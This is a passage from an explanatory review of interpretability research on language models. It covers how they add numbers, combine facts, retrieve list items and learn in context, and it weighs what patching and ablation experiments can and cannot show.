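Their patching experiment better fits the hypothesis that the network represents each digit separately. In the sum 5678 + 1234, they replaced the activation at one digit of the first number with the activation from a run in which that number was 9999. The network then answered as if only that digit had changed to 9. Patching the 5 gave 10912, the answer to 9678 + 1234, and patching the 7 gave 6932, the answer to 5698 + 1234.

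This happened even though a probe at the 3 in 1234 could recover the value 123, the whole number up to that point. If the later layers had used that value, patching the 3 should have changed the earlier digits as well, so the model apparently didn't use the information the probe found there. But Mistral gets each digit as a separate token, which makes separate effects more likely whatever the later layers do. In Llama 3, 375 is one token, so the digit edits by Levy and Geva are stronger evidence that a model separates the digits itself.

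A model could represent numbers as digits at the input and as approximate quantities at the output. The intervention that raised Mistral's answers worked best in the middle layers, at the position where the model produces its answer.

### A correct digit behind a wrong answer

In *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models*, Sun, Stolfo and Sachan (2025) studied what a model represents when it gets a sum wrong. They used Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, and three-digit sums chosen so that it had answered half of them incorrectly. In the later layers, probes recovered the correct first digit more than 90% of the time. Even if all the probes' mistakes were on sums the model got wrong, they must have recovered the correct digit for about 80% of those.

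This seems to favour an error in outputting the answer rather than in computing it. Sun and colleagues checked whether the probes might be doing the addition themselves. The probes could already read the digits of both inputs at layer 5, but could recover the correct result only in much later layers. Sun and colleagues concluded that the model has partial, noisy information about the correct answer and does not fully convert it into output.

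The choice of examples could also explain the probe's accuracy. Suppose the model can't determine whether a carry will reach the first digit, so it guesses between 3 and 4. Most of its errors will be on these uncertain sums, which will be much less common among its right answers. A probe that detects both the uncertainty and the model's guess can learn to choose the other digit, and it will often be correct even if the model has no information about the carry. A fairer test would use only uncertain sums, with right and wrong guesses in their natural proportions.

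### Addition with a helix

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, proposed a representation that combines circles with a line. They studied GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B on sums of two numbers below 100. In their account, the model represents a number a by a itself and by the pairs

cos(2πa/T), sin(2πa/T) for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100.

Each value of T gives a circle that repeats after T numbers. The circle with T = 10 gives the units digit, and the one with T = 100 is the larger circle described above. The line and a single circle would together trace a helix, so the whole structure is called a generalised helix.

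They tested the helix hypothesis in GPT-J by taking a sum such as 23 + 45, changing the first number, and replacing the new number's activation with the values the helix formula gives for 23. At the best layer, this raised the logit of the original answer by 7.21 on average. Patching in the real activation raised it by 8.34, and a polynomial formula with about as many terms raised it by 3.09. A helix fitted to the numbers in a random order had no such effect.

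This test is demanding because the formula keeps only nine values from a vector of 4,096. Its result supports the helix as a description of what the model uses to add. Kantamneni and Tegmark also found that a helix for the sum a + b fits the activations at the last position well. They conclude that the models run the Clock algorithm, which earlier work had found in small networks trained on modular addition.

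The evidence for the Clock is weaker than the evidence for the helix. Kantamneni and Tegmark found which layers turn the helices for a and b into the helix for a + b, but could not isolate how those layers do it. That step would distinguish the Clock, which multiplies coordinates, from the Pizza, which adds them first. The patching experiments also used only sums that the model got right, so they don't explain its errors.

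### A collection of simple rules

In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied many of the same models and reached a different conclusion. They used activation patching to find the components that matter for arithmetic. In Llama 3 8B, a few attention heads bring the numbers and the operator to the last position, where later layers raise the logit of the answer. Each of these later layers needs only about 200 neurons for this, roughly 1.5% of the neurons in that layer. A neuron here is a single unit in the part of a layer that processes each position separately.

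Many of these neurons respond to simple patterns. One is active for subtractions with a result between 150 and 180 and raises the logits of numbers in that range. For 226 − 68, it slightly raises the logit of 158, and neurons that respond to other patterns raise it further. Nikankin and colleagues call this a "bag of heuristics". They propose that the model gets the right answer by adding up many such small increases, without a general method.

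Two ablations tested this. The first switched off all the neurons for one pattern. Accuracy on problems that fit the pattern fell by an average of 29 percentage points, from about 95%, and fell less on other problems. The second switched off neurons for several of the patterns that an individual problem fit. This hurt performance far more than switching off the same number of neurons for unrelated patterns.

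The ablations show that the neurons matter on the problems their patterns predict. But Nikankin and colleagues had partly classified the neurons by how much they supported the correct answer to each problem, so some of this selective damage was to be expected. The ablations also don't show that the rules are unrelated. A neuron that is active whenever the result is even could implement a separate rule or form the T = 2 part of a helix.

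They also tried to explain the model's errors. One idea was that too few rules applied to the problems it got wrong. In a sample of 50 right and 50 wrong answers, however, the wrong ones had more relevant neurons on average. Those neurons gave the correct answer slightly less total support, which fits the account but would fit many others too, because any mechanism that produces a wrong answer has probably given the right one too little support.

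### Carries from too far to the right

Models that write one digit per token produce the first digit of a sum before the others, although a carry that starts in the units can change it. Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2025), in *The Lookahead Limitation*, propose that such a model uses only the next column to anticipate a carry. For 147 + 255, the tens add up to 9, so they produce a carry only if the units do. Without using the units, the model would have no way to determine whether the first digit is 3 or 4.

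They tested Mistral and Gemma, an earlier Google model, on sums chosen to separate this from a general difficulty with carrying.

| Sum | Tens digits add up to | Does a carry reach the hundreds? | Prediction for the first digit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 236 + 125 = 361 | 5 | No | Correct |
| 252 + 163 = 415 | 11 | Yes | Correct |
| 246 + 155 = 401 | 9 | Yes | Guess |
| 256 + 142 = 398 | 9 | No | Guess |

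The models did poorly on sums like the last two and well on the others. The sum in the last row has no carries, so a model that was only bad at carrying should have done well on it and worse on 252 + 163.

The overall accuracy fits this hypothesis less well than the published calculation suggests. Baeumel and colleagues calculated that a model with this limitation would get the first digit right 97.4% of the time, close to the results for both models. But they treated all 19 possible sums of two digits as equally likely. Of the 100 possible pairs of digits, 10 add up to 9, so a model that guessed on these would get the first digit right about 95% of the time.

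With a worked example in the prompt, Gemma scored 98.0% and Mistral 97.5%. If the test sums had random digits, the models must have got at least about 75% of the uncertain ones right. A model that ignored the units could get only about 55% of them right, by always guessing that there is no carry. This suggests that both models use some information about the units, though not enough to be reliable.

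Baeumel and colleagues also trained probes to read the answer's digits while the model was producing the first one. These recovered the units digit less than 24% of the time. But the units affect the first digit only through whether they add up to ten or more, and a probe for the exact digit may not detect that. The evidence comes from test sums and probes, without patching or ablation, so it better supports the claim that the model makes limited use of the units than the claim that it is strictly limited to one column.

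### Which accounts of arithmetic are compatible

The digit circles and the helix are largely compatible. Both include a circle for the units digit, and the tests so far can't distinguish a circle for the tens from one that repeats every hundred. The helix also includes a line for the size of the number, which fits the evidence from Zhu and colleagues.

The helix and bag-of-heuristics accounts conflict mainly over whether the neurons' patterns form one general method. When Kantamneni and Tegmark replaced the inputs of GPT-J's most important neurons with fitted waves, the model kept roughly 75% of its performance. Waves therefore describe most of what these neurons do, and separate rules could account for some of the rest. Kantamneni and Tegmark accept that the Clock may be only one of several methods the models use.

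A limited lookahead is compatible with either a helix or a bag of heuristics, because it concerns which columns affect the first digit, not how the model represents them. The experiments on the helix and the bag of heuristics used answers that fit in one token, so those models never had to output the first digit before the rest.

Different models may also add in different ways. In *Sparsity Moves Computation*, Smithline and Mascioli (2026) trained one-layer transformers to add 7 to three-digit numbers, and several designs learned to do it without error. The researchers then removed the part of the layer that processes each position separately and compared two designs that had made no errors. The standard design got 12% of the digits right. The other, which splits this part into several alternatives and uses only one for each token, got 44%. Its attention heads had taken over more of the computation.

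### Two facts that a model fails to combine

A model may correctly name John Lennon as the performer of "Imagine" and Yoko Ono as John Lennon's spouse, but fail to complete "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is". This is a two-hop question, and Lennon is the intermediate entity. Three different faults can produce the same wrong answer. The model may never identify Lennon, it may identify him in a layer too late to look up his spouse, or it may identify him in time but fail to pass the information to the last token position.

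Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024), in *Hopping Too Late*, studied these failures in six models from the LLaMA 2, LLaMA 3 and Pythia families. They removed questions that a model could answer by a shortcut, such as those it still got right when the prompt was only "The spouse of Imagine is". They then compared the questions the model answered correctly with those it got wrong despite answering each half correctly.

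To test when a model had identified John Lennon, the researchers saved its activation at the word "Imagine" and inserted it into a different prompt. That prompt listed several names with short descriptions and ended with a placeholder, whose activation they replaced with the saved one. If the model then wrote about Lennon, they counted the saved activation as representing him.

The intermediate entity was present in 41% to 78% of the failures, depending on the model, so failure to find it can't be the whole explanation. As with a probe, though, its presence doesn't show that the model used it when answering the original question.

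### Back-patching

Biran and colleagues suspected that the later layers lack some of the knowledge needed for the second step. If a model can look up a person's spouse only in layers 10 to 20 but doesn't identify Lennon until layer 22, the layers that could look up his spouse have already run.

In the back-patching test, researchers save the activation from a later layer, run the same prompt again, and insert the activation at the same position in an earlier layer. This gives the model another chance to use the layers in between. In the example, moving the activation from layer 22 to layer 9 would send the representation of Lennon through layers 10 to 20.

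Patching corrected between 32% and 66% of the failures, depending on the model and the position patched. The table gives the results for patches at the end of the first step, for example at the word "Imagine", and the average layer in which the intermediate entity first appeared there.

| Model | First appears, correct answers | First appears, failures | Failures corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 2 7B | 8.9 | 9.1 | 41% |
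| LLaMA 2 13B | 7.7 | 7.4 | 32% |
| LLaMA 3 8B | 8.9 | 11.9 | 39% |
| LLaMA 3 70B | 27.1 | 29.2 | 57% |
| Pythia 6.9B | 5.4 | 4.9 | 66% |
| Pythia 12B | 5.0 | 6.3 | 63% |

The corrections show that these models often contain the facts needed and can reach the answer if some layers run again. This is good evidence against the idea that the two facts are too weak to combine.

The evidence that lateness is the cause is less consistent. In four of the six models, the entity appeared later in failures than in successes, but in one of those four the difference was only 0.2 layers. Pythia 6.9B had the most corrections, although the entity appeared slightly earlier in its failures. LLaMA 3 8B had the longest delay and the second-fewest corrections. Six models are too few to establish a trend, but lateness alone doesn't predict how often back-patching works.

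The success rates also depend on a generous rule. Biran and colleagues counted a failure as corrected if any pair of layers produced the right answer, and a 32-layer model has about 500 pairs. If each pair had an independent 0.1% chance of producing the right answer by luck, 39% of failures would count as corrected. Neighbouring layers have similar activations, so the pairs are not independent and luck would probably contribute less than that. Moving activations from unrelated prompts between the same layers would give a better estimate of luck's contribution.

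In LLaMA 2 13B, patches at the end of the first step worked best when the saved activation came from a lower layer. Biran and colleagues explain that this gives the model a better chance of finding the intermediate entity. At the last position, patches worked best when they moved an activation from an upper layer to a lower one, which leaves more layers for the second step. Both patterns fit a model that needs more layers, but the first suggests that some failures occur before the model has found Lennon. Back-patching could repair either fault, so a successful repair does not by itself identify the cause.

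A different patch could help separate these two explanations. A researcher could save the activation for Lennon from a prompt that names him, then insert it at the word "Imagine" in a two-hop question the model gets wrong. If the model never retrieved Lennon, inserting the activation at the layer where it normally appears in successful runs should correct the answer. If the model retrieved him too late, inserting the activation at that late layer should change nothing, but inserting it earlier should correct the answer.

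## Hypotheses drawn from behaviour that interventions overturned

For arithmetic and two-hop questions, interventions supported at least part of what researchers had inferred from the errors. Two broader hypotheses about how language models use their prompts have held up less well. The first concerns how a model finds an item in a list, and the second concerns which components let it learn a task from a few examples. Some interventions had supported both, but later researchers changed the first conclusion by testing longer lists and the second by controlling for components that perform two functions.

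### The lost-in-the-middle curve

Liu, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Lost in the Middle*, gave language models a question along with 10, 20 or 30 short Wikipedia passages, only one of which contained the answer. They varied that passage's position in the prompt. The models, all since replaced, generally did best when it came at the beginning or the end, so accuracy plotted against position forms a U. At its worst, GPT-3.5-Turbo scored below the 56.1% it achieved with no passages.

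Some models produced the same curve on the simpler task of looking up a random key in a list of up to 300 key-value pairs. Others, such as Claude 1.3, were nearly perfect at every position.

At least two mechanisms could make a model less accurate on items in the middle of a prompt. The model could find items by their place in the list, using a record of places that is precise near the ends and blurred in the middle, or it could look items up by name but attend only weakly to the middle. The cause may also differ between the two tasks. When Liu and colleagues put the question before the material as well as after it, performance on the key-value task became nearly perfect, while the way accuracy varied with position hardly changed for the Wikipedia passages.

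*Make Your LLM Fully Utilize the Context* (2024) attributes models' weakness in the middle of long texts to their training data, from which they rarely learn that any position may matter. Training Mistral 7B on questions whose answers depended on short segments of long texts reduced the weakness considerably. This may explain where the weakness comes from, but it is compatible with both retrieval by place and retrieval by name.

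The curve also changes with the model and prompt length. *HELMET* (2024) tested prompts of up to 128,000 tokens and found that models generally favoured the material nearest the end. In long prompts, they often did better with a fact in the middle than with one at the start.

### Evidence for position from short lists

Researchers had better evidence than the curve for retrieval by position. Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, studied stories in which two characters each fill a container with a drink. In a simplified version, Bob fills a bottle with beer, then Carla fills a cup with coffee, and the question is what Carla believes the cup contains. In a second story, the drinks are different and Carla goes first, filling her cup with tea.

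The researchers took the activation at the last token of the second story and inserted it into the first. If the activation carries the word "tea", the model should answer "tea". If it carries Carla's name, the answer should still be "coffee". If it carries only the fact that the answer comes first, the model should answer "beer", which is wrong for both stories. In Llama 3 70B, patches at layers 34 to 52 consistently produced the equivalent of "beer", and patches after layer 56 produced the equivalent of "tea". So the model seems to work out the answer's position and then fetch the word there.

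This is strong evidence, but only for short lists. In a list of two, every item is either first or last, so the test can't show whether a mechanism fails in the middle. *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?* (2023) also swapped activations in prompts with only two or three groups of entities. Two other studies used seven groups and still found a positional mechanism, but it predicted the models' answers much less well.

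### Three ways to retrieve an entity

*Mixing Mechanisms* (Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger, 2025) compared three mechanisms using prompts that list up to 20 groups, such as "Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie, and Tim loves tea. What does Tim love?"

- The positional mechanism works out that Tim is in the fourth group and fetches the food or drink from the fourth group.
- The lexical mechanism keeps the name "Tim" and fetches whatever belongs with it.
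- The reflexive mechanism has already obtained a pointer to the token "tea", and follows the pointer to that token.

All three give the answer "tea", so this question can't distinguish them. The researchers therefore took an activation from a second prompt, "Joe loves ale, Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam, and Tim loves tea. What does Ann love?", and inserted it at the last token of the first prompt.

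| What the activation carries | Where it leads in the first prompt | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| The second position (positional) | Joe's group | jam |
| The name "Ann" (lexical) | Ann's group | ale |
| A pointer to "pie" (reflexive) | Pete's group | pie |
| Nothing that affects the answer | Tim's group | tea |

A transformer needs something like the reflexive mechanism because each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens. To answer "Who loves tea?", the model has to retrieve "Tim", which comes before "tea". The activation at "Tim" therefore can't contain anything about tea, so the model can't find Tim by searching for the entity that goes with tea. It can instead store a pointer to "Tim" at the later token "tea" and retrieve it from there.

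The results in the table could come from an activation that carries a pointer to "pie" or from one that carries the finished answer, "pie". To distinguish the two, Gur-Arieh and colleagues changed the second prompt so that Ann loves cod, which does not appear in the first. If the activation carried the finished answer, the model should output "cod". If it carried a pointer, the model should not, because the first prompt has no "cod" to point to. The model did not output "cod" when they patched the same layer as before. It did when they patched one layer later, which shows that it could name a food absent from the prompt.

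### What the model does in the middle of a list

The researchers tested nine Gemma, Qwen and Llama models with 2 to 72 billion parameters. They ran two tasks on every model and all ten tasks on two of the smaller ones. In lists of 20 groups, the positional mechanism determined the answer almost alone when the patch pointed to the first or last group. When the patch pointed to the middle, the positional mechanism accounted for only about 20% of the answers.

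That 20% is compatible with retrieval by a noisy position. If position alone determined the choice, with normally distributed errors and a standard deviation of two groups, the model would pick exactly the right group about 20% of the time and land within two groups of it about 80% of the time. Many of the remaining answers did cluster around the position in the patch. The better evidence against a purely positional mechanism is that the models also gave the answers predicted by the lexical and reflexive mechanisms, even when those were far from that position.

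To measure each contribution, Gur-Arieh and colleagues gave every group i in the list a score:

score(i) = position term, a bell curve centred on the patched position + lexical weight, if i is the lexical group + reflexive weight, if i is the reflexive group.

The bell curve's width depends on the position, and the lexical and reflexive weights depend on where their groups are in the list. With 20 groups this comes to 44 adjustable numbers. The researchers fitted them to Gemma 2 2B's answers on one task, then predicted its answers for held-out combinations of the three positions. They scored how similar the predicted and actual probabilities were, from 0 (no overlap) to 1 (identical). The ranges below cover questions about the first, second and third entity in a group.

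| Account | Similarity to the model's probabilities |
|---|---|
| Exact position only | 0.42–0.46 |
| Equal probability for every group | 0.44–0.57 |
| Blurred position only | 0.69–0.84 |
| Lexical and reflexive only | 0.67–0.68 |
| All three, with blurred position | 0.94–0.96 |

The combined account is clearly the best. The paper's claim of 95% agreement comes from its average score of 0.95, which doesn't mean that the account predicts 95% of answers correctly. Gur-Arieh and colleagues contrast this score with an average of 0.44 for exact position, which they call the prevailing view. The improvement is smaller for someone who started from the lost-in-the-middle curve, because that curve suggests a blurred position, which scores up to 0.84 on its own. Adding the other two mechanisms still improves the fit substantially.

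The mixture also depends on which entity the question asks for. When the answer was the first entity in its group, removing the lexical term made almost no difference, but removing the reflexive term lowered the score from 0.95 to 0.69. When the answer was the last entity, removing the lexical term lowered the score most. One would expect this pattern if the model relies on pointers where attention can't look forward.

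In ordinary prompts the mechanisms support each other. When the researchers made the position agree with the lexical or reflexive group, Gemma consistently gave the answer that both predicted. When they removed the entities that the lexical and reflexive mechanisms would have retrieved, its answers were scattered around the patched position. A model can therefore answer accurately even though its positional information is poor, and someone who saw only the correct answers would not suspect the weakness.

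Gur-Arieh and colleagues also inserted filler sentences between the groups. As they added more filler, the lexical mechanism weakened and positional information became less precise. With 10,000 tokens of filler, positional information had nearly disappeared from the first half of the list, apart from the first group. They suggest these changes together might explain the lost-in-the-middle effect. The changes could also fit the preference for recent material that *HELMET* reports, but the experiment measured responses to patches, not the causes of mistakes in documents, and its lists were much more regular than Wikipedia passages.

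### Induction heads and the falling loss

The second hypothesis came from a performance curve rather than a bias in errors. A model's loss on a token is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to that token, so a lower loss means a better prediction. Loss usually falls as a text goes on, because the model has more earlier text to base its predictions on. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) called this in-context learning and measured it as the difference in loss between the 50th and 500th tokens of a text.

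In models with more than one layer, the difference rose from less than 0.15 to about 0.4 during a short period early in training. A difference of 0.4 means the model typically gives the correct token about 1.5 times as much probability at the 500th position as at the 50th. During the same period, the models developed induction heads, attention heads that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what came after it. If "Durs" was followed by "leys" earlier in a story, an induction head raises the probability of "leys" the next time "Durs" appears.

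An induction head normally depends on a head in an earlier layer, which marks each token with the one before it. That would explain why one-layer models developed neither induction heads nor much in-context learning. When the architecture was changed so that a single layer could do what both heads do, one-layer models acquired in-context learning too. Ablating induction heads in small models also removed much of their in-context learning.

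Olsson and colleagues proposed that induction heads might account for most in-context learning in large models as well, by a looser matching that treats similar tokens as repeats. They had no ablations for their largest models and described this part of the evidence as correlational. They also noted that other mechanisms could appear at the same time as induction heads, because both depend on the model's ability to combine layers, which it learns at that point.

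"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" reports one error that closely fits the behaviour of induction heads. In the opening paragraph of *Harry Potter*, "Mrs" is followed by "Dursley" twice before the first mention of "Mrs Potter". After the abrupt change in training when induction heads form, the model became worse at predicting "Potter" there because it expected "Dursley" again. This supports the claim that the model copies earlier patterns, but it doesn't show that copying is how the model learns a new task from examples.

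### Function-vector heads

People more often use "in-context learning" to mean that second ability, also called few-shot learning. Suppose the prompt is "hot: cold, tall: short, big:". Exact copying doesn't help, because "big" has not appeared before. The model has to work out that the task is to give opposites.

Researchers had found another group of attention heads that might do this. The researchers average these heads' outputs over many prompts for the same task to get a function vector, which represents the task. When they add it to the model's activations on a prompt without useful examples, the model often performs the task anyway.

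Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, compared function-vector heads with induction heads in 12 models, from 70 million to 7 billion parameters. They scored each head on both roles. For the induction score, they gave the model a random sequence repeated twice and measured the share of the head's attention that went to the token after the current token's previous occurrence. For the function-vector score, they shuffled the answers in a prompt so that its examples were misleading, replaced the head's output with its average output on correct prompts, and measured how much the probability of the right answer increased.

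The two groups mostly contained different heads. In seven of the 12 models, the top 2% of heads by each score did not overlap at all, and in the rest the overlap was 5% to 15%. But the scores were correlated. In most models, the leading function-vector heads ranked at around the 90th to 95th percentile for induction, and the leading induction heads ranked about as high for function vectors.

### Ablation with exclusion

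This correlation can make an ablation misleading. Pythia 6.9B has 1,024 attention heads, so a function-vector head at the 92nd percentile for induction score ranks about 82nd. Ablating the top 10% of heads by that score removes it too. If the model then does worse at few-shot learning, the loss of the function-vector head may be the reason.

Yin and Steinhardt ablated each head by replacing its output with its average (mean ablation), because replacing it with zero might give later layers an unusual input. They first ablated the heads with the highest scores. Removing function-vector heads reduced few-shot accuracy more than removing induction heads did, but removing induction heads still reduced it more than removing random heads, as earlier studies had found.

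They then repeated the experiment, ablating only induction heads that were not in the top 2% for function vectors, and only function-vector heads that were not in the top 2% for induction. In models with more than a billion parameters, removing these induction heads did about as little damage as removing random heads. Removing these function-vector heads still lowered accuracy substantially. The effect attributed to induction heads in the earlier ablations apparently came from a few heads with high scores for both roles.

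Excluding the shared heads removes them from the comparison, so the experiment does not show what they were doing. If one of them contributes through copying, that contribution is not counted as evidence for induction. The evidence that function-vector heads matter is less ambiguous, because those with low induction scores still had a large effect.

The selection method is another reason to expect function-vector heads to do better in this comparison. Researchers identify these heads by how much they help a model answer few-shot tasks correctly, but identify induction heads by where they attend in random text. Yin and Steinhardt used separate tasks for scoring the heads and testing the ablations, which prevents a head from doing better because of one particular task but doesn't remove this difference in selection. The result is good evidence that most induction heads are unnecessary for few-shot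 learning in the larger models. It is weaker evidence that function vectors fully explain how those models do it, and it doesn't address whether the calculation resembles Bayesian inference or gradient descent.

### Two measures with the same name

When Yin and Steinhardt measured the loss difference that Olsson and colleagues had used, the result with exclusion was nearly reversed. In models with more than 345 million parameters, removing induction heads affected the loss difference more than removing function-vector heads, although the gap narrowed in larger models.

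The two abilities that researchers call in-context learning depend on different heads to different degrees. This makes sense, since copying helps to predict the many repeated names and phrases in ordinary text, while a list of opposites may contain no repeats. A model could lose much of its ability to copy names and still complete the list. Olsson and colleagues had explicitly distinguished the two meanings of the term and chosen to study the loss. Much of the disagreement comes from treating evidence about one ability as evidence about the other.

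The timing in training is also less informative than it first appeared. In the Pythia models, induction heads appeared around step 1,000 of 143,000, and function-vector heads around step 16,000. Few-shot accuracy began to rise when the induction heads appeared and continued to improve afterwards. Many heads that became function-vector heads had high induction scores earlier in training that later declined, but no function-vector head became an induction head.

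Yin and Steinhardt suggest that induction heads may be an early version of function-vector heads. If so, the timing would be evidence about how the ability developed, not about which heads support it in the finished model. A researcher could test this by suppressing induction heads during training and seeing whether function-vector heads still appear. They also consider whether the shared heads combine induction with something else, but this would make it harder to explain why function-vector heads with low induction scores matter so much.

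### More copying without better learning

If induction heads drove few-shot learning, one might expect training that strengthens them to improve it. Sabry and Belz tested this in *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough* (2025) by adding short sequences of random tokens to the training text, each followed by a copy of itself. They trained models with 0.13, 0.5 and 1 billion parameters and gave each version the same amount of computation.

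In the two smaller sizes, the copied sequences made induction heads appear in earlier layers and in slightly greater numbers, but few-shot performance hardly changed. At these sizes, stronger signs of induction did not predict better learning. The largest models are less useful for this argument because their results are compatible with induction heads helping. The one trained only on ordinary text did best on tasks such as capitalising a word or choosing an item from a list, and it also had earlier and stronger peaks of induction activity than the models trained on copied sequences.

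Sabry and Belz then ablated the heads with the highest induction scores in each layer and, for comparison, the same number of random heads. The table shows the change in average score on these tasks.

| Model size | Training text | Induction heads removed | Random heads removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.13B | Ordinary | −22.6% | +17.0% |
| 0.13B | With copied sequences | −4.9% | +7.3% |
| 0.5B | Ordinary | −14.6% | −4.2% |
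| 0.5B | With copied sequences | −10.3% | +3.8% |
| 1B | Ordinary | −19.5% | −4.0% |
| 1B | With copied sequences | −14.5% | −2.6% |

The models trained on ordinary text lost more when their induction heads were removed. Sabry and Belz conclude that this training made a few heads essential, while training on copied sequences produced more heads that could replace one another. This is plausible, but removing random heads caused an increase of 17%, which suggests that the results for the smallest model are noisy.

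These ablations did not exclude function-vector heads, which may explain why the damage also seems to conflict with the finding that induction heads hardly matter for few-shot learning. The researchers chose the top 2% of heads in each layer, with a minimum of one. None of the models has more than 24 heads in a layer, so if the same minimum applied to the ablations, the researchers removed one head from every layer, or between 4% and 8% of all heads. Some of these may have been function-vector heads with fairly high induction scores. Repeating the experiment without ablating function-vector heads would show how much of the damage came from induction.

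### Readable patterns in latent reasoning

A pattern inside a network can mislead in the same way as a pattern in its behaviour. Before answering, latent reasoning models feed an internal vector, called a latent thought, back in as the next input several times instead of writing out intermediate steps in words. Earlier researchers found signs of a search in a model called Coconut. After one latent thought, the model gave some probability to several possible next steps, and with further thoughts it gave more to those that led to the target. In another model, CODI, they found intermediate results of arithmetic problems and concluded that the model was using its latent thoughts as a scratchpad.

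*Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations* (Aswal, Palmeira Ferraz and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the patterns appeared only in models that feed their thoughts back. A control trained in the same stages as Coconut, but with fixed placeholder tokens in place of the latent thoughts, showed the same search pattern. A version of Coconut that kept the feedback but changed the order of the training stages showed the reverse pattern. The placeholder model also produced more readable intermediate results in arithmetic than CODI did.

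These controls show that the patterns can appear without feeding thoughts back, but they don't show whether Coconut and CODI use their latent thoughts. To test that, the researchers removed the latent thoughts while the models were answering.

| Model | Following links, intact | Following links, thoughts removed | Arithmetic, intact | Arithmetic, thoughts removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coconut | 98.0% | 97.8% | 35.7% | 7.7% |
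| Coconut, altered training order | 96.0% | 91.8% | 30.8% | 39.1% |
| CODI | 80.0% | 80.0% | 41.8% | 25.6% |
| Placeholder control | 95.4% | 95.6% | 26.4% | 21.4% |

Coconut did equally well without its latent thoughts on the task where the search pattern had appeared, which involved following links between concepts. It therefore didn't need the apparent search to find the answer. A patching experiment supported this conclusion. After the researchers corrupted a prompt, restoring the original activations at the prompt's tokens brought back the original answer, but restoring them at the latent thoughts did not.

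In arithmetic, Coconut and CODI depended on their latent thoughts. Restoring all of the thoughts together recovered more of the original output than restoring the prompt did. But the experiment restored whole vectors, so it doesn't show that the readable intermediate results within them caused the effect. One model even did better with its thoughts removed.

Aswal and colleagues argue that the influence of latent thoughts is a matter of degree, and that even those in the link-following task have some. Part of their evidence is that answers changed when they greatly amplified the directions to which the model's loss was most sensitive. This shows that a strong enough disturbance can affect the answer, but not that the model normally uses those directions. The main experiments also used small models based on GPT-2, with six latent thoughts each.

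### Refuted, narrowed or replaced by a mixture

An intervention refutes a hypothesis when the hypothesis predicts an effect that does not occur. For example, removing Coconut's latent thoughts left its accuracy almost unchanged, which refutes the claim that it relies on a search through them to follow links. The arithmetic ablations, by contrast, are consistent with the scratchpad hypothesis, but the readable intermediate results no longer support it, because a control without feedback also produced them. To defend the scratchpad hypothesis, someone now needs to change one of those results and show that the answer changes accordingly.

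Experiments have narrowed the induction-head hypothesis. The claim that few-shot learning depends mostly on induction heads does not hold in the models above a billion parameters that Yin and Steinhardt tested, though in their smallest model the two groups of heads had similar effects on few-shot accuracy. The hypothesis remains a reasonable explanation for part of the fall in loss from earlier to later tokens in a text. Sabry and Belz's results are evidence against the related inference that stronger signs of induction mean better few-shot learning, but they do not show that induction heads are useless.

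Models retrieve items from a list using a mixture of mechanisms, not position alone. Position still largely determines the answer at the ends of a list, so the conclusion from experiments on two or three groups holds for the inputs they used. It does not extend to the middle of a long list, where models also rely heavily on lexical and reflexive mechanisms. If models used position alone, they would make far more errors there than they do.

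## Why patching and ablation can leave several mechanisms standing

Interventions have taught researchers things about how models do arithmetic, list retrieval and few-shot learning that the models' answers alone could not. But two different mechanisms can produce the same output after a swap, just as they can produce the same wrong answer. An intervention can also disturb a network in ways the researcher did not intend.

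### Counting the explanations of a tiny network

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) took networks small enough for a computer to search and looked for every explanation that passes the usual tests. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and had learned XOR, which outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1.

There are several ways to compute XOR. One is to check whether at least one input is 1 (OR) and whether both are (AND), then answer 1 if OR is true and AND is false. Another is to check whether only the first input is 1 and whether only the second is, then answer 1 if either check succeeds.

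To find circuits, the researchers took each possible subset of the network, removed everything outside it, and kept the subset if it still computed XOR. They then tried to assign a logic gate, such as AND or OR, to every neuron in each remaining subset by dividing the neuron's activations into 0s and 1s. They found 85 perfect circuits with an average of 535.8 interpretations each, or about 45,500 in total.

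One circuit can have two interpretations. For example, suppose its output is three times the activation of one neuron minus twice the activation of another.

| Inputs | First neuron | Second neuron | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 and 1, or 1 and 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 and 1 | 2 | 3 | 0 |

A neuron computes OR if every activation of 1 or more counts as "on", and AND if only its highest activation does. So the first neuron could compute OR and the second AND, or the other way round, and both interpretations fit every ordinary run.

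An interchange intervention separates them. On the inputs 0 and 1, we replace the first neuron's activation with the 0 it has on the inputs 0 and 0. The output falls to −2, which counts as 0. We would expect this if the first neuron computes OR. If it computed AND, the output should have stayed at 1, because AND is false for both pairs of inputs.

The circuit search did not score its interpretations by interchange interventions, so the figure of 45,500 is little evidence of how many interpretations such interventions can rule out. The second search did use them. The researchers started from an algorithm, looked for groups of neurons that might hold its intermediate values, and measured how often the output after a swap matched the algorithm's prediction. They tested only two of the 56 XOR formulas they had listed. Both had placements with perfect scores, 159 in all.

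Méloux and colleagues count two placements of the same algorithm as incompatible explanations, which exaggerates the disagreement. If one layer computes a value and the next layer passes it on, a swap in either layer will work, and both placements will be correct. The perfect scores for two different algorithms are harder to dismiss. But XOR has only four distinct inputs, so each algorithm was tested on few distinct swaps. An algorithm for three-digit addition could be tested on many more.

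Méloux and colleagues also varied the size of the network and the number of functions it had to learn. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect placements from 8 to 3,700. Fewer than 2% of the networks had only one perfect placement, and none had only one circuit interpretation. Training a network on several logic functions at once reduced the numbers, at least up to four functions. A language model is far larger than these networks and trained on far more tasks, so it isn't obvious which effect would be stronger.

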